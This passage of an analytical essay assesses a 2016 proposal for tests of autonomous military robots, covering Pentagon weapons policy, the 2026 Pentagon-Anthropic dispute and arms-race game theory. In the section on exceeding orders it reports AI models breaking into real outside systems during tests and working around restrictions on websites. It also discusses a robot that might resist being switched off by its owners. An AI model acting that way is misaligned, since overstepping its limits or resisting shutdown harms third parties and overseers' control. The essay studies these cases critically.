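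The exercise doesn't support that conclusion. Taiwan is among the most familiar subjects in writing about China and the United States, so failing to mention it doesn't show that a model can't imagine the unprecedented. The students missed it too, and that doesn't show that they are incapable of original thought. Each exercise ran once, without a comparison team, on a model that was already more than a year old. Wilcox and Metcalf fairly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential."

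A mathematical result has since refuted the general claim. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that in October 2026 an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of a method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allowed. Much of computer science had relied on that hypothesis, so the model had presumably been trained on text that supported it. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own refutation with a computer-checked proof.

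Mathematics is a favorable case for AI because a program can check proofs and reject the wrong ones, so a model can produce a thousand failures without harm. A military staff has no comparable way to check war plans. It can test them in a wargame, which rests on assumptions the enemy may not share, or try them in combat. Wilcox and Metcalf make a similar point when they warn that machines practicing against themselves will learn the wrong lessons from bad starting data. The discoveries of 2026 do not refute that objection, which applies to any AI that passes the spontaneous doctrine test only in simulation.

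A small piece of newer evidence had appeared by September 2026, when Hill and Thompson repeated their case on the U.S. Army War College podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026). An unsigned reply in the comments mentions a foreign officer at the college who had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. According to the reply, the two plans were broadly similar but differed in emphasis and detail. If this account is accurate, the agents were competent planners but did not find the better way of fighting that the test requires.

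### Exceeding orders and refusing them

In the disciplined initiative test, robots are out of contact and have orders that don't suit the situation. Hill and Thompson want them to disobey when changing or exceeding the objective would serve the commander's larger aim, or when an order is illegal, immoral or too risky. They give no historical example, but the Vicksburg campaign has a good one. Grant recalled in his memoirs that, as his army closed on the city, he was ordered to turn back and join another force first. Grant replied that his superior would not have given the order if he had known the army's position, and pressed on.

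So Grant was right to ignore an order, and Sherman had been right to follow one that he thought disastrous. A robot that always obeyed, or always trusted its own judgment, would have failed in one of these cases. A trial would need pairs of scenarios like this, with the same order and one changed fact. Experienced commanders would have to decide the right response to each scenario beforehand, because a robot judged by results could pass by luck.

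Even a good robot would often be wrong when it disobeyed, because most orders are sound. If 2% of orders deserved to be overridden, and a robot recognized 95% of those but also misjudged 5% of the sound ones, then in 1,000 orders it would rightly disobey 19 times and wrongly disobey 49 times. A commander who learned only that a robot had left its post would have to assume it had probably made a mistake. The cause might also be a broken sensor, or an enemy who had worked out what makes the robots disobey.

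AI models have already exceeded their instructions in ways nobody wanted. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is close to an accidental run of the fifth test, because the models kept following orders that no longer fitted the facts when they should have stopped.

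Another Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers unintended actions on real websites. In most of those cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though Anthropic called the impact minimal. Incident reports collect failures, so they can't show how often models stop when they should. But these cases illustrate why it is hard to want initiative in a machine. Grant also worked around an obstacle to reach his goal, and his case differs from the models' in whether the person in charge would have approved.

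Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models rules such behavior out. It puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A robot built on this principle would have turned back from Vicksburg. It could still refuse an unlawful order, because refusing means doing less than it was told, so the two halves of the fifth test may require quite different machines. Commanders could restore some initiative by writing orders that state an aim and a few firm limits, since a robot could then change its objective within those limits without breaking a rule. But such orders give a robot only the freedom the commander thought to grant, and the test is about situations the commander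 did not foresee.

### Self-preservation and a single mind

Hill and Thompson wanted robots that value their own survival but can give it up, as Spock does in *Star Trek II* to save his ship. Software can behave this way without desiring anything if it weighs the possible loss of the robot against the value of the task. A robot worth $2 million that faces a 30% chance of destruction should then accept any task worth more than $600,000. It is harder to decide what a bridge or a soldier's life is worth in the same units. The designers would also have to make sure the robot counts destruction by the enemy as a loss but not being switched off by its owners, or it would have an incentive to resist them. In Ukraine, both sides have largely avoided the question by using cheap drones that destroy themselves on impact.

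Hill and Thompson also blamed the division of war into domains on the limits of human minds, which a single AI acting everywhere at once would not share. But physics also plays a part. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a single AI could not control both a submarine and an aircraft for long, or a group of robots under the jamming that the paratrooper test assumes. Any flaw in a single AI would also affect every vehicle it controlled. And AI may benefit from a division of labor too. When Nehme and colleagues asked for one robot that could cross all ten easy obstacles, no agent's design crossed more than six in simulation. They also tried several arrangements in which specialist agents each designed for one obstacle and another agent combined the designs. In the best arrangement, three of the four AI models produced a robot that crossed seven. But they tried each arrangement only once,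 and the first version cut one model's score from five obstacles to two.

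## Judging the policy advice: building first, and the replies to it

Hill and Thompson's advice to start building autonomous weapons at once rested on three beliefs: that American policy hindered these weapons, that rivals would otherwise get them first, and that owning them would strengthen the American position in arms control talks. They give each belief only a few sentences in the December essay. Hill had explained the reasoning more fully in August in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, written with Joseph Brecher, a retired Army colonel, and Colonel Heath Niemi. Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016) argued that legal and ethical limits were putting American forces at risk of a decisive disadvantage.

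### Whether policy forbade the weapons

Hill and Thompson were wrong to write that Pentagon policy "expressly forbids even the development" of autonomous systems that can select and attack targets when communications fail. The clause on lost communications in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covers only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link drops, such a weapon must not choose targets that no authorized person has selected. The drafters presumably wanted to prevent a drone approved as semi-autonomous from becoming an autonomous weapon if its communications were jammed.

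Another paragraph required two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve weapons designed to choose their own targets, both before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous drone that broke the rule on lost communications could go through the same review. A few uses were exempt, including supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack, and nonlethal force, such as jamming, against equipment.

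Brecher and colleagues mistook one of these exemptions for the outer limit. They wrote that the directive restricted fully autonomous systems to "non-lethal, non-kinetic force," but that was only the kind of force such systems could use without the senior review. Six days later Kevin Schieman, an Army strategic plans and policy officer, corrected them in the same magazine. His *Killer Robots* (2016) explained the two rounds of approval and added that the secretary of defense could waive most of the requirements in an urgent case. (The directive gives that power to the deputy secretary, and the legal review could not be waived.) Hill and Thompson described a ban in December, four months after this correction of much the same mistake was published. Ashton Carter, whose later "always" they were attacking, had signed the directive as deputy secretary in 2012.

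Lawfare describes the same misunderstanding, that the directive banned certain weapons, as widespread both inside and outside the Defense Department. A former official from the office that later rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many insiders thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. The essay's complaint is therefore partly justified, because an engineer who believes in a ban will behave much as if there were one. But the remedy for a misread policy is to explain it, which would cost much less than a new weapons program.

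The actual rules hardly restricted early research, because review came later. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the directive was revised, explained that it does not cover the early phase of laboratory work and field experiments. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still in that phase at the time. The Army could therefore probably have run all five of the essay's tests as experiments without seeking either approval. The strictest American limit in 2016 was Carter's spoken promise, which bound nobody after he left office.

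### The policy from 2023 to late 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped the clause on lost communications. It kept the two rounds of senior approval but widened the exemptions slightly to include supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A weapon must still attack within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more instructions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The waiver clause no longer exempts the legal review from being waived, but another paragraph still requires the services to conduct one.

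Outsiders cannot tell how often anyone uses these procedures. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer adds that senior officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons.

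In 2026 the dispute shifted from the Pentagon's own rules to the limits its suppliers set. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but judged current models too unreliable to power them. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then had Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*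 (2026).

The first court rulings conflicted. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal district court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused the company's request to pause the government's measures, which undid the injunction.

Amodei's position is closer to Hill and Thompson's than it looks. They too conceded that the machines of their day were not good enough at discrimination, and objected to turning "not yet" into "never." Nobody in the dispute seems to have proposed a measure of "reliable enough," and the essay's milestones could have helped provide one. A contract might have allowed the forbidden use once a model got below an agreed error rate in something like the hostage rescue test. That would not have fully satisfied the Pentagon, which also objected to a supplier having any veto. The White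 House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews to follow. It is unclear whether a new version appeared by the September deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored modest changes to the definitions.

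Meanwhile the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect data on failures and near misses. Those records would help because drones without a data link otherwise leave little evidence of their mistakes. But the rule on stopping a system, if read strictly, would disqualify the robots in the paratrooper test, since nobody can reach them. The draft also assigns the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

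By autumn the government was organizing to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command, devoted to autonomous warfare (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the next steps in December. Schieman had predicted in 2016 that the real obstacles would be slow purchasing and a shortage of ideas about how to use the machines. That prediction has held up better than the belief in a ban. The Trump memorandum also blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations.

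### Whether rivals would go first

Brecher and colleagues presented the choice between full autonomy and human control as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two opponents each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither side wants full autonomy for its own sake, because people might lose control of the weapons. But Brecher and colleagues assumed that autonomous weapons decide faster and keep working when the enemy disrupts communications, so a side that kept human control might lose to one that did not.

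They gave no numbers, so suppose that a side with autonomous weapons gains 3 points when it fights a human-controlled enemy, and the enemy loses 3. If both sides have autonomous weapons, the advantages cancel out. Either way, a side that has them gets 1 point less because it risks losing control of them. In each cell below, the American payoff comes first.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival chooses full autonomy |
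|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **United States chooses full autonomy** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

The United States does better with full autonomy whether the rival forgoes it (2 instead of 0) or adopts it (−1 instead of −3). The rival faces the same choice, so both adopt it and end up at −1, when both could have had 0 by forgoing it.

Autonomy is the better choice only if its advantage, *a*, is greater than the loss from its risk, *c*. The condition is *a* − *c* > 0 against a human-controlled rival and −*c* > −*a* against an autonomous one, and both simplify to *a* > *c*. If the advantage were only 0.5 points, human control would be the better choice against either rival and there would be no dilemma.

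Schieman's main objection is, in effect, that *a* may not be large. He did not think it obvious that fully autonomous weapons would clearly outperform semi-autonomous or supervised ones in the foreseeable future. Autonomous systems are open to hacking and electronic attack too, and it is hard to make a machine follow a commander's intent. Schieman expected success to come from systems that vary their degree of autonomy with the mission. The game does not represent such systems, because Brecher and colleagues counted any human intervention as human control, even if a person only approves the release of a weapon.

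They also argued that authoritarian governments would worry less about the dangers. In the game, this gives the rival a lower *c*, which makes it more likely to build but does not change the best American reply. With an advantage of 0.5 and an American *c* of 1, the United States should keep human control even if it is certain that the rival won't. It loses 0.5 points by keeping control and 1 point by giving it up too. "They will do it anyway" is a reason to build only if the weapons are worth having against an enemy who has them, which Schieman questioned.

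The war in Ukraine partly supports each side of this argument. Jamming has mattered as much as Brecher and colleagues expected. But a drone that homes in on a target chosen by a person also survives jamming, so part of the advantage they credited to full autonomy is available without full autonomy. Russia appears to have fielded drones that choose their own targets, as Brecher and colleagues feared, but these had not come to dominate the battlefield by September 2026. That suggests a modest advantage so far, though the drones are cheap and at an early stage, and the advantage could grow.

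The August essay also contains the only warning in this group of writings that gives a date. It said that in 2018 readers "may expect battalions" of Russian autonomous systems, while Western governments would still be wrangling over the wording of their own restrictions. No such battalions are known to have appeared. The best-known Russian ground robot of 2018, the Uran-9, was remote-controlled, and its operators in Syria repeatedly lost contact with it. The V2U drone did not enter combat until 2025. The warning was therefore at least seven years early and wrong about the kind of weapon, though it was right about the wrangling.

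### Whether having the weapons gives leverage

Hill and Thompson wanted the United States to enter arms control talks "from a position of strength." Countries had already been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

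The UN group was still negotiating a draft text in 2026. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war, reports that the group's first session of the year ended in Geneva on 6 March with delegations sharply divided. Several countries wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control," and the group was supposed to prepare recommendations for a review conference in November. About 30 countries had called for a ban, which the United States did not support. American policy calls for human judgment but not manual control of the weapon, so a person may exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch it. Outside the UN talks, the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by late 2024.

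None of this tests the leverage argument well. Brecher and colleagues thought rivals would hold back if they knew the United States could fight with fully autonomous weapons, so a government that will not confirm having them gets little of that benefit. To use the weapons as leverage, a government must also want something in exchange, and a country that opposes a ban has no obvious use for a bargaining chip that might secure one.

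The argument also fits badly with the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, a rival who learns that the United States has chosen autonomy does best by choosing it too. Brecher and colleagues replied that these dilemmas depend on imperfect information and that players who know each other's choices tend to cooperate. But in the table, autonomy is the better choice whether or not a player knows the other's choice.

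Information would help in a slightly different game. Suppose the slower side still loses 3 points when outpaced, but the faster side gains only 0.5, perhaps because neither wants to start a war. A country should then match an autonomous rival (−1 is better than −3) and refrain if the rival refrains (0 is better than −0.5). Here inspections could keep both sides' weapons under human control, because each side would mainly need reassurance that the other was refraining. This game seems at least as plausible a picture of relations between nuclear powers, and it supports talking before building.

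However, inspection would be much harder than it was for nuclear missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a software change can let a drone attack without a person's approval and leave no visible sign on the outside.

The historical examples in the August essay do not help much either. Brecher and colleagues recalled that the United States and Germany dropped the submarine rules of the 1930s once war came. But if countries abandon treaties so easily, a country with a strong bargaining position can get only a treaty that will not hold. They also complained that the United States had accepted limits on mines and cluster munitions in the Ottawa Treaty. That treaty covers antipersonnel mines but not cluster munitions, and the United States never joined it, although in 2014 it adopted a policy of following much of it outside Korea. A more relevant precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding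 laser weapons, which countries agreed before such lasers had spread, under the same convention they now use for talks on autonomy. The United States had been developing some of these lasers, however, so even this case does not show that countries would have listened to one with nothing to give up.

### The case restated, and the essay's reception

Hill returned to the argument in September 2024 with *Beyond Belief*, in which Hill and Gerras urged the United States to lead in developing "empowered military AI," meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They gave new reasons to expect rivals to build it. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could replace missing recruits, and authoritarian rulers may prefer weapons that cannot stage a coup. Their hopes for treaties had also become more modest. They expected arms control to fail to stop the development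 of these systems but thought it might still prevent a ruinous arms race. They kept the point about leverage, writing that "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms."

Hill and Thompson's most useful proposal is to find out what the machines can do by testing AI systems against human experts in simulated battles full of uncertainty. The systems would have to "be better than the best," which extends the standard for hostage rescue to military decisions in general. One reader suggested in the comments that the Army's combat training centers could host the trials. That is sensible because units there already fight a practiced opponent who is trying to win.

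But Hill and Gerras applied the standard unevenly. They asked readers to give up unproven assumptions of human superiority and, in the same paragraph, to assume that machine superiority in war is inevitable. They would accept that AI cannot beat the best people only after probably decades of honest effort and hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. On those terms, almost no result could show that the research program had failed while it was still funded. A fairer plan would name in advance intermediate results that would justify slowing down, such as no reduction in wrongful shootings after a certain number of trials. Beating the experts in a simulation also would not settle whether a government should use the system, which Hill and Gerras treat as a separate question.

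*Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* seems to have attracted little attention. Schieman was answering the August essay, and no published reply to the December one is well known. It also does not appear to have become a standard reference in the debate over autonomous weapons. The timing may not have helped, since it came out between Christmas and New Year, about three weeks before Carter left office and his promise lapsed. The lack of replies is little evidence of whether the argument is right, but it meant that nobody pressed Hill and Thompson to define an "operationally effective" team or to correct the sentence about lost communications.
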